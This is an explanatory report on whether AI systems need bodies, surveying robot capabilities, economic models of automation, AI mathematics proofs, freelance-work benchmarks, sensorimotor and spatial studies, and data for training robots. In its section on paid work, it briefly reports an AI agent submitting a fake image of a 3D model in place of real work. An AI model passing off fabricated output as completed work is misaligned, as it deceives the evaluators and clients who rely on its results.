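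A generally intelligent AI may not automatically be good at controlling robots, though Binder expects any AI that can do every remote job to be able to operate one. In Anthropic's tests, general-purpose AI models did far better with robot arms when they supervised a specialised robot model than when they controlled the arm directly. Even then, the combination did worse than the specialised model alone, except on tasks the specialised model couldn't do, where the strongest general models helped. The gap is shrinking as general models improve, which Binder would predict.

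### What robots could do in 2026

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, Epoch AI, February 2026) gives the best overall picture of robots working without human control. It sorts 14 tasks into five levels of readiness, based on the best robot available for each task, whatever its shape.

| Level | What it means | Tasks at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Early research | Robots have done only fragments of the task | assembling IKEA furniture, cooking simple meals |
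| Significant limits in the lab | Robots have shown individual skills under severe constraints | connecting cables inside a PC, inserting small objects, watering plants, cleaning a kitchen, taking out the trash |
| Validated in the lab | Robots have shown most of the skills fairly reliably in controlled settings | sorting packages, folding laundry, tidying a bedroom |
| Pilot deployment | Robots do the job in a few places or with a limited scope | delivering food, transporting people inside buildings |
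| Production deployment | Robots do the job commercially and are worth their cost | picking varied items in warehouses, inspecting things underwater |

Of the 11 tasks that mainly involve handling objects, only warehouse picking had reached production. Amazon's Vulcan arm picks items as different as books and bags of sweets at close to human speed, and roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such systems are over 99 percent reliable. As Lee would expect, the warehouse is built around the robot, and Vulcan alerts a person when it gets stuck.

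How well robots fold laundry depends heavily on the item. DYNA Robotics' machine folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with no human help, at about 60 percent of human speed and with a 99.4 percent success rate. Physical Intelligence's robot could fold a wider range of clothes, but it succeeded with 95 percent of T-shirts and shorts and only 75 percent of harder items such as jeans, which took it at least ten times as long as they take a person.

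Robots were typically 3 to 10 times slower than people. At those speeds, a robot working 20 hours a day would do as much as a person does in between two and just under seven hours. The calculations that predict fast growth assume that a robot works at least as fast as a person, so the slower speeds weaken them, but perhaps not by much. Binder's $30,000 robot would take 18 to 60 weeks to pay for itself instead of six, which is still an excellent investment. Slow robots would do more harm where they left an expensive machine idle.

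Rivière and Denain consider transfer to new objects and settings a bigger obstacle than speed. Most robots in their survey had trained for one task in one setting, and nobody had shown that they could handle a different lock, kitchen or plant pot. Companies have already automated most jobs that justify so much preparation for a single task. To replace workers more widely, robots have to handle unfamiliar objects and places with little extra training.

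Developers have made progress on this since February. On 20 August the start-up Generalist announced a model that can complete a new task after one human demonstration. Shortly afterwards, according to Understanding AI, Skild AI said its S1 model could do the same from a single video, for tasks lasting up to ten minutes. If such models are reliable in ordinary workplaces, the main obstacle in Epoch AI's survey will be much smaller than it was in February.

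Working robots still lag behind these results. In May, a robot in a Chinese pharmaceutical warehouse took about 40 seconds to move each box, and staff had to spend five minutes training it for every new product. The maker says newer installations are twice as fast. Robots still can't do longer jobs, such as rebuilding an engine. The memory of Physical Intelligence's most recent model covers only about the past 15 minutes of its own work.

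### The tasks left over

Suppose robots learn to do nearly everything but not quite everything. The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti argue that the remaining tasks would then hold back the whole economy. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call these tasks weak links. Leaving out a term for general productivity, they calculate output like this:

Y = (Σ αᵢ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

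Yᵢ is how much of each task gets done, and αᵢ is the task's importance. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily extra work on one task can make up for too little of another, and Jones and Tonetti assume it is below 1. If an economy has two equally important tasks and σ is 0.5, the formula becomes 1 ÷ (0.5/Y₁ + 0.5/Y₂). Output is 1 when one unit of each task gets done. If machines then do a million units of the first task while people still do one unit of the second, output rises to just under 2, and more of the first task can never raise it to 2.

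When they fit a fuller model to American history and run it forward, automation gradually speeds up growth. Output is only 4 percent higher in 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19 percent higher in 2060. They call the numbers very preliminary, partly because they asked ChatGPT to estimate how much of each industry had been automated.

Binder replies that automation frees people to work on whatever the machines can't do. Suppose a factory has 100 workers spread evenly over 20 essential tasks, and machines take over 19 of the tasks. If the 95 displaced workers leave, the five people on the last task limit the factory to its old output. If all 95 move to the last task, the factory can produce 20 times as much before it runs short of labour. Binder thinks somebody will probably have automated the last task too by the time the economy has grown that much, which would take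 a little over four years at one doubling a year.

This doesn't refute Jones and Tonetti, because their model already lets workers move to the tasks that still need them. The two analyses differ mainly in the pace of automation. Jones and Tonetti project it from the historical record, while Binder asks what would follow if AI could suddenly do almost everything. Their figures for 2040 and 2060 therefore have little bearing on his scenario, and we can't infer from his twentyfold growth how soon it might arrive.

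Binder's reply also assumes that the freed workers can do the remaining tasks and are in the right places. Lee points out that if a mine in Chile needs a person for one job in a hundred, that person has to be at the mine. But if companies automate 95 to 99 percent of a job, as Lee predicts, then by Binder's arithmetic output could grow 20-fold to 100-fold while AI still depended on people for the rest of the work.

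## Do AI systems without bodies reach a limit?

Clumsy robots limit what AI can do in the physical world, but they may not limit how well it thinks. If intelligence needs a body, AI systems without one should fall short even at desk work. Researchers have looked for such a shortfall in mathematics, paid computer work, and language models' spatial reasoning and knowledge of the senses. Psychologists have also studied people born without sight or arms to find out how much a mind can learn about things it has never experienced.

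### Mathematics

In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. About 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to prove that they can, because a fluid acted on by a smooth outside force can reach infinite speeds, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). On 20 November the mathematicians Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who also relied heavily on AI, announced a stronger result that needs no outside force.

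Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, also announced a bigger result that day, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes how he and Anthropic's model Claude proved this 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checkers.

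None of these AI systems had a robot body. Their results refute the implication of Brooks's physical grounding hypothesis that a system needs its own sensors and actuators to reason at the highest human level. They also refute any version of the symbol grounding argument that predicts a system will reason poorly if its words have no direct connection to things.

Someone who believes in embodiment could object that people with bodies helped, but human guidance doesn't rescue the strong claim that a model without a body can't reason about advanced mathematics. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises Alpöge's own account of his role. He began in an easier area of mathematics, then steered the search towards one where he might combine two ideas. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Buckmaster says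 OpenAI took up its Navier–Stokes method after hearing about his unpublished work, though OpenAI denies having seen it. If a model couldn't reason about advanced mathematics, it couldn't have supplied the crucial step in a proof, however well someone guided it.

The proofs are compatible with some weaker claims about the role of bodies. Some psychologists and linguists think people build abstract ideas out of bodily experience, for example by understanding numbers as positions along a path. If so, models may have learned those ideas from mathematicians' writing, and the proofs don't show that mathematics could have begun without bodies. The proofs also don't contradict Harnad's claim about meaning, because he counts mathematics as symbol manipulation, which doesn't require grounding.

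Mathematics is also the easiest case for an AI without a body. Lean can check a model's proof without any physical action, and few other kinds of work offer such quick and reliable feedback.

### Paid work and open-ended work

The Remote Labor Index covers a much wider range of work. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built it from real freelance projects, which took professionals a median of about 11.5 hours and paid a median of $200. The 240 projects are worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Human judges compare an agent's work on each project with a professional's, and the agent's score is the share of projects on which they judge its work to be at least as good.

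The best agent scored 2.5 percent in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent by July 2026. In November, Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent, about twice the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to figures released with Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

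Better models only partly explain the rise. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), the evaluators added a second agent in July that inspected the work like a demanding client and sent it back for correction. Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 on a project, compared with $50 for other models. Neither change gave the agents a body, so the rise still shows how far they can improve without one.

The index is a better test than mathematics of whether AI needs a body, because its 23 fields include 3D modelling, architecture and computer-aided design. Work in these three fields requires the spatial judgement that Fei-Fei Li says language models lack. An overall score can't show whether agents improved as quickly at this work as at writing code. There were also some bad failures, such as in July, when GPT-5.5 submitted a fake image of a 3D model that a judge could detect only by opening the model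 and inspecting its geometry. Fable 5.2 still fails on nearly three in five projects.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, who study AI's effects on society, think AI is progressing much more slowly on open-ended tasks than on tasks where success is easy to verify. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they call this gap a "growing chasm". When they had leading AI agents conduct open-ended AI research and write papers about it, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers.

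Epoch AI found a similar weakness when it gave models its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned an average of 65 percent of the available marks. The following month, Epoch tested six models, including newer versions of both. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

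Lack of a body is a poor explanation for this gap. Planning a research project is no more physical than proving a theorem, yet models are much better at proving theorems. The two tasks differ in how easily someone can check the answer. Developers can train a model on millions of proofs that a computer marks as right or wrong, but an expert may need days to judge a research plan, and two experts may disagree. If lacking a body were the main problem, models should do worst on work with physical content, whether or not it was easy to check.

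A body might still help with some open-ended work. Graphic designers have looked for exit signs in crowded stations, and that experience may help them notice a confusing layout that a model would miss. This is a reasonable guess, but neither set of results tests it. A robot would also give a model more tasks with clear outcomes, such as putting a cup on a shelf without it falling off. Practice on such tasks would help the model handle objects, but it is hard to see how it would teach the model which research questions are worth asking.

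### What models know about seeing and moving

A model could do well at desk work and still have a poor grasp of what things look, smell and feel like. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* by having models rate about 4,400 words that people had already rated. Seven of the ratings covered qualities not tied to a particular sense or movement, such as how exciting a word is or how easy it is to picture. Six measured how much people experience a thing through each sense, including the sense of what is happening inside the body, and five measured how much they experience it by moving the legs, hands, mouth, torso or head. For "flower", for example, one rating was for smelling and another was for using the torso.

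People's ratings differ, so Xu and colleagues used human disagreement as the standard. They checked whether each model's ratings matched individual people's at least as closely as people's ratings matched each other's. The table shows how many of the ratings met this standard for each model.

| Model | Trained on images? | General (out of 7) | Senses (out of 6) | Movement (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
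| GPT-4 | yes | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | no | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | yes | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | no | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Across all four models, the pass rate was 57 percent for general ratings, 17 percent for the senses and 10 percent for movement. The case for embodiment predicts this pattern. Xu and colleagues suggest that people may write less about movement than about sights and sounds, or that movement may be harder to understand without a body.

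The researchers also tested whether training on images helps. If it does, a model trained on images should improve most on qualities connected with sight. In people's ratings, how easily they can picture something is closely related to sight, while taste is almost unrelated to it. How closely a quality is related to sight accounted for about 70 percent of the variation across qualities in GPT-4's improvement on GPT-3.5, but only 26 percent of the variation in Gemini's improvement on PaLM. GPT-4 also improved on qualities related to touch, although it has no sense of touch.

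That supports the view that a camera can supply some of what text lacks, but the evidence is not very strong. GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many ways besides training on images, and Gemini was also trained on images but did not pass on any of the sense ratings. *Multimodal Language Models Show Evidence of Embodied Simulation* (Jones and Trott, 2024) found another sign that images help. Models trained on both images and text picked up shapes that a sentence only implies. For example, a sentence about an egg in a skillet implies a fried egg, not one in its shell.

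A model that scores low on rating tests may still have the knowledge being tested. It may know that people smell flowers but be bad at turning that knowledge into a number from 0 to 5. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) gave the small model GPT-4o-mini extra training on people's ratings of some words, then tested it on others. They compared which words the model and people treated as similar. Agreement rose from 0.19 to 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement.

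Training on ratings from Dutch speakers raised the score on English words to 0.58, so the model had learned more than a list of answers. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, yet they also improved the model's ratings of movement, from 0.11 to 0.35. A version trained on the same kind of information in question-and-answer form improved much less. The model improved without a body, perhaps because the extra training taught it to use the rating scale for knowledge it already had, or perhaps because it learned something new from human reports of experience.

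Newer models do better on ratings. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) repeated a different rating experiment on 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Across 14 qualities, from colour and taste to morality, the best model's ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with people's. The expected correlation between two groups of people is about 0.87. Larger models did better, so this gap may continue to close.

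Chlapanis and colleagues found a much larger gap when models had to come up with their own answers. They gave each model 293 abstract words and asked it to list the properties, situations or associations that came to mind. They counted how many answers for each word concerned the senses and movement, feelings, social life, or other words. No model's pattern correlated with people's above 0.38, while the correlation between groups of people was about 0.97. A second experiment with different words gave almost the same result, and neither larger models nor models trained on images did reliably better.

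The details make this less clear evidence for embodiment than it seems. The models mentioned the senses and movement about as often as people did, although for different words. They fell furthest short on feelings and gave too many word associations instead. Part of the difference between models and people also came from the training that turns a raw language model into a helpful assistant. Models without this training were moderately closer to people, although they had no bodies either.

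In two small models, Chlapanis and colleagues also found internal signals that tracked the human ratings, sometimes more closely than the models' answers did. This suggests that models learn more about the senses from training than their answers normally show.

*Can GPT replace human raters?* (2025) found a similar weakness with figures of speech. Models judged the familiarity of metaphors about the mind well, but did only moderately well with metaphors about physical things. Together, these studies show that language models treat words differently from the way people do, especially words tied to the body. Researchers make such comparisons to find out whether a language model is a good model of the human mind, as *Symbols and grounding in large language models* explains, but a model can be a poor copy of a person and still be capable. For example, GPT-5.4 may associate "justice" with other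 words where a person would think of anger, but that doesn't show it would reason badly about a court case.

### People born without a sense or a limb

In *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 2)*, Trott looks for evidence that people can know about things without sensing them. He points out that if human understanding depends on the body, models trained only on text can't understand language as people do. People born blind are a useful test, because much of what they know about appearances must come from other people's words.

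*Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) compared how sighted adults and 20 adults blind from birth ranked animals by size and height and sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour. The two groups largely agreed about everything except colour.

This was surprising because colour is the easiest of these features to put into words. If blind people learned about animals mainly by remembering descriptions, such as "elephants are grey", they should have done best on colour. Their mistakes suggested that they inferred an animal's features from the kind of animal it was. Someone who knows that a bat is a flying mammal can work out that it probably has fur and wings without hearing anyone describe one.

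A later study from the same group, *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021), found that blind people were less likely than sighted people to say that bananas are yellow, but understood colour in much the same way. Both groups expected two bananas or two stop signs to be the same colour, but not two cars. They also gave similar explanations, and made similar predictions about invented objects. So people can learn how colour works without seeing it, and blindness seems to affect this general understanding less than it affects knowledge of individual facts.

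Other studies test whether people need to be able to make a movement to understand it. According to one theory, we recognise an action by imitating it in the parts of the brain that control our own movements. The psychologists Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza tested this with people born with no arms or very short ones, who can't imitate a hand movement even in imagination. *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation* (2016) reports eight experiments in which these people recognised, predicted and remembered arm and hand actions as efficiently as others did, although individuals varied.

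In a later study, published in 2023, Vannuscorps and Caramazza reduced each action to a few moving points of light. People born without arms recognised arm actions less accurately than leg actions in these displays, but had no such difficulty when they could see the whole body. Having arms therefore seems to help people recognise arm actions when the picture is poor, but isn't necessary for understanding them under ordinary conditions.

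All these people have bodies, which makes the comparison with AI much weaker. Someone born blind can stroke a cat, hear how big a room is and walk around a table. Xu and colleagues note that touch and internal sensations overlap with what people know from sight, so other senses can make up for some of the loss. People born without arms can watch other people's hands, and many become very skilled with their feet. Their brains also evolved through a long line of animals that could see and move. A language model has none of these advantages, although it has been trained on far more descriptions than any blind person could hear.

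The studies are therefore good evidence that no single sense or limb is essential, and that people can learn a great deal through language about things they have never experienced. They can't show what happens when every sense is missing.

### Judging space

Tests of spatial reasoning come closer to the skills that a body might teach. *Thinking in Space* (2024), by Jihan Yang, Fei-Fei Li and colleagues, introduced VSI-Bench, a set of more than 5,000 questions about 288 videos of real indoor spaces. A model watches a video and then has to count the chairs, estimate the size of the room, plan a route through it, or say whether the bin would be to the left of someone standing at the stove and facing the table. Questions like the last one require the model to combine views that never appeared in the same frame.

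People averaged 79 percent and the best model 45 percent, but the gap varied widely by type of question. People were almost perfect on directions and routes, which required them to imagine moving around a room, while the model got fewer than half of those questions right. The model was about as accurate as people at judging the sizes of objects and rooms from video, even though it had never moved through a room. This fits the idea that moving through the world teaches something that watching doesn't.

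Later work suggests that models can learn much of the same skill from more video. In *Cambrian-S* (2025), Shusheng Yang and colleagues trained a model on a large set of questions, mostly about recorded and simulated indoor scenes, and raised its VSI-Bench score by about 30 percentage points. The model improved without moving around a room, but it still performed poorly on a harder test that required tracking objects through very long videos.

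Some of the improvement on such tests may not come from better spatial reasoning. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025), Ellis Brown and colleagues showed that a model could learn to guess many VSI-Bench answers without watching the videos, because rooms tend to be typical sizes and certain counts recur often. They produced a version of the test with fewer answers that can be guessed this way.

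In March 2025, Google DeepMind released ERQA alongside its Gemini Robotics models. The test has 400 multiple-choice questions about pictures of situations a robot might face, such as which way a gripper should move to pick something up, or whether a task is finished. The best model at the time answered about half of them correctly. Five months later, OpenAI reported a score of about 66 percent for GPT-5, a general-purpose model. This large gain didn't require giving the model a body.

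These results are all at least a year old, and models have improved so much since then that the results are a poor guide to what AI can do in late 2026. In a more recent test, AA-3D, models build interactive 3D scenes, which requires them to put objects in sensible places. Claude Fable 5.2 came first in November with a rating of 1,271, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026). It was 67 points ahead of the next model, which on the usual scale for such ratings means judges would prefer Fable's scene about 60 percent of the time. But the ranking compares models only with one another, so it can't show whether they have caught up with people.

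Two other results suggest that a model can learn a good deal about physical things without handling them. *Exploring Spatial Schema Intuitions in Large Language and Vision Models* repeated three psychology experiments on the basic spatial ideas in language, which people are thought to learn by moving around as infants, and found that models' answers correlated with people's. Anthropic also reports that Fable 5.2 designed three working electronic devices from scratch before its November launch. But designing a circuit depends more on written knowledge than on a feel for objects, so this result is better evidence about engineering than about spatial skill.

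### Does robot data help with anything else?

The most direct test of whether a body makes AI more intelligent would be to give a model one and see whether it improves at tasks that involve no robot. A developer could train two copies of a model with the same amount of data and computing power, but replace some of one copy's data with recordings from robots, then test both in subjects such as geometry, physics and planning. If experience with a body builds general intelligence, the copy trained on robot data should do better.

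No one appears to have published an experiment of this kind on a leading model. Most research on combining the two kinds of data is about the opposite question, whether text and images from the internet make robots more capable.

The closest thing to a test is an older Google experiment. In *PaLM-E* (2023), Danny Driess and colleagues further trained language models of several sizes on a mixture of images, text and robot data, then measured how well the models could still do ordinary language tasks. The smallest lost 87 percent of its earlier performance at generating text, and the largest lost about 4 percent. These results don't suggest that robot data made the models better at language. But robot data made up less than a tenth of the mixture, so it may not have caused the losses, and there may have been too little of it to show a benefit.

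A proper test would also need a third copy of the model, trained on the same robots' videos but without the motor commands. It would be like the passive kittens in Held and Hein's experiment, which saw what the active kittens saw but didn't control it. If the copy trained with motor commands did better than the third copy at geometry or planning, that would be evidence that acting in the world improves thinking. If the two did equally well, any advantage over the copy without robot data would have come from the robots' videos, and a developer could get the same benefit from more video.

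## How much robot experience does physical skill require?

A model needs training data to learn to control a robot, whether or not robot data also makes it better at thinking. Language models learned from trillions of words that people had already written. Robots had no comparable archive, and some roboticists expect general-purpose robots to take a long time because someone has to build that archive.

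### Why the data didn't already exist

A language model learns by predicting the next word in text that already contains the answer. A robot model learns in a similar way, by predicting the next motor commands from camera images and the angles of the robot's joints. It can only train on recordings that include the commands along with the images and joint angles, and until recently few people had a reason to make such recordings. A cooking video, for example, has images but no motor commands.

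Factories have millions of robots, but companies save little of the data, as Ken Goldberg (2025) points out in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*. Much of it would be of little use anyway, because a general-purpose robot has to learn from varied movements and a welding robot repeats the same ones all day. Goldberg is a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-founded Ambi Robotics, which makes package-sorting machines.

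Many recordings of robots doing varied tasks come from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot while a computer stores the video and the position of every motor. In The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), Goldberg complains that eight hours of this tedious work produce only eight hours of data.

### How many robots would close the gap?

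Goldberg estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view all the text and images used to train a leading model. The largest set of teleoperation data he knew of covered only about one year.

A rough check gives a similar figure for text alone. Someone reading 250 words a minute without stopping would get through about 13 trillion words in 100,000 years. By LeCun's figures, models train on 10 trillion to 30 trillion tokens, and a token is a little shorter than a word.

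One robot that recorded day and night would need 100,000 years to match this. More robots reduce the time in proportion.

| Robots recording day and night | Time to record 100,000 years of data |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 years |
| 1,000 | 100 years |
| 54,000 (humanoids counted from January 2025 to September 2026) | about 2 years |
| 100,000 | 1 year |
| 4.66 million (industrial robots in operation in 2024) | about 8 days |

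The last row shows why counting robots isn't enough. If the world's industrial robots all ran without a break, they would make 100,000 years' worth of movements in just over a week, but most of those movements would be repeats.

If people teleoperated the 100,000 robots, the operators would cost more than the machines. Running one robot around the clock takes about four people working 40-hour weeks, so the fleet would need more than 400,000 operators. At an assumed $10 an hour, they would cost almost $9 billion for the year, compared with $3 billion for the robots at today's average humanoid price. The blog post *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* gives a much higher cost per robot, with a rough guess of about $1 billion to run 1,000 robots for a year.

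Google tried a small version of the fleet approach. In 2016, a team led by Sergey Levine, who later co-founded Physical Intelligence, reported using up to 14 robot arms to pick objects out of bins over two months. Each arm tried a grasp without human control, checked whether it was holding anything, and added the result to a shared training set. The arms made about 800,000 attempts in roughly 3,000 robot-hours and gradually learned to correct their aim as they reached.

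Two years later, Google used seven arms for about 800 robot-hours with a better learning method. The new system picked up unfamiliar objects in 96 percent of attempts, compared with 78 percent for the earlier approach. The better learning method had therefore helped more than additional robot time. But both systems learned only to grasp objects.

### What the comparison with text assumes

The 100,000-year figure is based on treating an hour of robot movement as equal to an hour of reading, though nobody knows the true ratio. A robot's cameras and joints produce far more data per second than a reader takes in, but most of it is redundant, like most of what a child sees.

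*How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* tries to allow for this by counting only one useful token per camera frame, at ten frames a second. Its target is 2 trillion tokens, the amount of text used to train Meta's 2023 model Llama 2. One robot would need about 6,300 years to collect that many. The post then multiplies by roughly ten, because no robot does something informative every second, and arrives at 70,000 robot-years. This does little to confirm Goldberg's similar figure, because the post combines a much smaller target with a lower estimate of how much useful data a robot collects per hour. Different guesses could easily have given 1,000 years or a million.

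Goldberg's comparison also assumes that physical skill takes as much data as language, and he thinks it takes more. But a language model's training text covers law, chemistry, gossip and dozens of languages, and a robot that loads dishwashers needs little of that. Many robot models also start from a model trained on internet text and images, so they don't need robot data to learn what a dishwasher is.

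People learn manual work from far less experience. A 20-year-old has been awake for about 13 years in total and can learn most manual jobs in months. Evolution gave people bodies and brains suited to this work, an advantage robot models lack. Still, the comparison suggests that the 100,000-year figure reflects how inefficiently today's models learn, and a better learning method could reduce it without more robots.

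Finally, pooling a fleet's data helps only if one robot can learn from another's. A reader of the blog post doubted this, since two robots with different hands may need different movements to pick up the same cup. Physical Intelligence has since produced evidence that skills can transfer between robots. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues had a model fold a T-shirt with a pair of large industrial arms, although its training data included no examples of those arms doing laundry. The arms were longer and heavier than most of those in the training data and needed a different way of handling the cloth. The model did about as well as expert operators did on their first attempts with the same arms.

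### The largest datasets

Several companies now have much more than a year of data. Physical Intelligence collected about 10,000 hours in a year for its first general model. IBM's *The data gap that's holding back robotics* reports that Scale AI gathered over 100,000 hours in a year. By early 2025, Ambi Robotics had recorded 22 years of its machines sorting packages. The start-up Generalist has the largest of these collections. Its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reports that the company had 270,000 hours in November 2025 and was adding over 10,000 a week. By April 2026 it had more than half a million.

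| Collection | Hours | Years of non-stop recording | Who or what made the movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical Intelligence, first general model | about 10,000 | 1 | robots |
| Scale AI, one year's collection | over 100,000 | 11 | not specified |
| Ambi Robotics | about 190,000 | 22 | package-sorting robots at work |
| Generalist, November 2025 | 270,000 | 31 | people with recording devices |
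| Generalist, April 2026 | over 500,000 | 57 | people with recording devices |

Generalist's 57 years are less than a thousandth of Goldberg's target. At 10,000 hours a week, reaching the target would take about 1,700 years. If the collection kept growing at the same percentage rate as between November and April, Generalist would get there in about five years, though five months of growth is a weak basis for a forecast.

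The last column matters more than the totals. When Generalist announced GEN-0, it credited a network of "data collection devices and robots". In April, the company said it had trained the base versions of both GEN-0 and its successor, GEN-1, without any robot data. The data came from people who wore or held cheap devices during millions of everyday activities. Collecting the biggest dataset for training robots therefore required almost no robots, though it did require thousands of devices and people to use them.

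### Does more data produce better robots?

To test whether the extra hours help, Generalist trained copies of GEN-0 on different amounts of this data. It then gave each copy the same additional training on 16 sets of tasks, such as building with Lego, packing fast food and handling clothes. Different people had collected the earlier data and the task data in different places, so the models couldn't succeed just by remembering a room.

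Copies with more early training were better at predicting the next movement in all 16 sets. For any one set, the error followed a power law:

L(D) = (D_c ÷ D)^α

L is the prediction error, D is the number of recorded movement sequences, and D_c and α are constants fitted to each set of tasks. Under such a law, every tenfold increase in data cuts the error by the same proportion. If α were 0.1, ten times as much data would cut the error by 21 percent, and cutting it by another 21 percent would take ten times as much again.

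A robot can drop things even when its model predicts movements well, so Generalist also tested real robots. Success rates rose with the amount of early data when each copy had only 5.6 hours of data for the specific task. The best results, up to 99 percent, combined all the early data with more than 550 hours of task data. A model with a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, soon stopped benefiting from more data, while models with six and seven billion kept improving.

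GEN-1 reached 99 percent with about an hour of robot data per task. Generalist compared it with GEN-0 and with a version of GEN-0 without early training.

| Task | No early training | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

The difference between the first and second columns is better evidence of the effect of data, because it comes from adding the early training to the same kind of model. GEN-1 also involved more computing power, new algorithms and practice by trial and error, so nobody can tell how much of the difference between the second column and GEN-1 came from the additional hours.

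The model Generalist announced in August needs even less. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports an average success rate of 59 percent on ten short tasks, such as opening a jar, after a single example lasting 3 to 12 seconds. With five minutes of examples and ten small rounds of adjustment, success rose to 83 percent. Those rounds changed the model's parameters by less than 0.15 percent, from which Generalist infers that the model already had most of the skill and only had to reorganise it.

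At Physical Intelligence, Ai and colleagues trained π0.7 on a different mixture of data: demonstrations from many kinds of robot, human video, internet data, and recordings of earlier models at work, including their failures. Training on failures would normally teach a model bad habits, so the team labelled each recording with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5, and whether the robot had made a mistake. When the robot is working, it is instructed to act as in a fast recording with the top quality score and no mistakes.

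One π0.7 model matched earlier models that each specialised in one task, such as making espresso or folding laundry, and it built boxes faster than the specialist. Removing either the labels or the recordings of earlier models at work from the training data lowered performance, especially speed. A robot can therefore produce useful training data without an operator steering it, even when it fails, though people still had to mark the mistakes.

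### Simulation

A simulated robot costs little to copy and can't break. Goldberg agrees that simulation works well for flying, walking and even backflips. Handling objects is harder to simulate because the outcome depends on friction, slight bending and exactly where two surfaces touch. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass.

In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked three AI coding agents to solve Push-T, a task in which a robot nudges a T-shaped block into a matching outline. All three solved it in simulation, two reaching 95 percent success in about two hours. Two of the three failed with real robots, because the block slid a little differently each time and their programs couldn't handle the variation.

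Mixing simulated and real data works better than relying on simulation alone. *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* uses a 2025 experiment by Abhiram Maddukuri and colleagues for its estimates. In that experiment, a humanoid's training set had 10 real demonstrations of a task and 1,000 simulated ones. Across the tasks they tried, adding simulated data improved real-world performance by an average of 38 percent. This useful gain doesn't show that 1,000 simulated demonstrations are as useful as 1,000 real ones.

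The blog post more cautiously assumes that simulation can replace 90% of the robot data, and that human video can replace 90% of what remains. That would cut its 70,000 robot-years to 700, which 1,000 robots could collect in about eight months. If simulation and video taught mostly the same things, a risk the post acknowledges, the second saving would disappear and collection would take seven years.

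### Human video

Goldberg estimated that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but he thought it would be of little use for training robots. Software can't yet recover the precise three-dimensional path of a finger from an ordinary video, and he didn't expect that to change in the foreseeable future.

In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) avoided part of the problem by training a model on 20,854 hours of video from head-mounted cameras, which give a close view of the hands. They used standard software to estimate the position of each hand. The estimates were noisy, as Goldberg had warned, but the model still learned from them. When the team varied the amount of video from 1,000 to 20,000 hours and kept the later robot training the same, each doubling reduced the prediction error by about the same amount. Real robots also completed more of their tasks when the model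 had trained on more video.

The full training sequence added 50 hours of people doing tabletop tasks, recorded with the same type of camera the robot uses, and only 4 hours of robots doing the same tasks. The model then trained on up to 100 teleoperated demonstrations of each test task. The tests required fine finger control, such as separating one card from a deck or moving liquid with a syringe. The model's average success rate was 54 percent higher than that of a model trained only on the demonstrations.

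Physical Intelligence tested whether a few hours of human video could teach a robot something that wasn't in its robot training data. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) filmed people for three to five hours per task. They trained one copy of a model on related robot data alone, and another on the same kind of robot data plus the video.

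| What only the human video showed | Robot data alone | With human video |
|---|---|---|
| A spice rack in an unfamiliar home | 32% | 71% |
| A dresser in an unfamiliar home | 25% | 50% |
| New objects to clear from a table | 53% | 63% |
| Sorting eggs by colour | 57% | 78% |

The model gained little or nothing from the video unless it had already trained on robot data from many tasks, places and types of robot. Kareer and colleagues found that the model's internal representations of human and robot movements were similar after this varied training but separate after narrower training.

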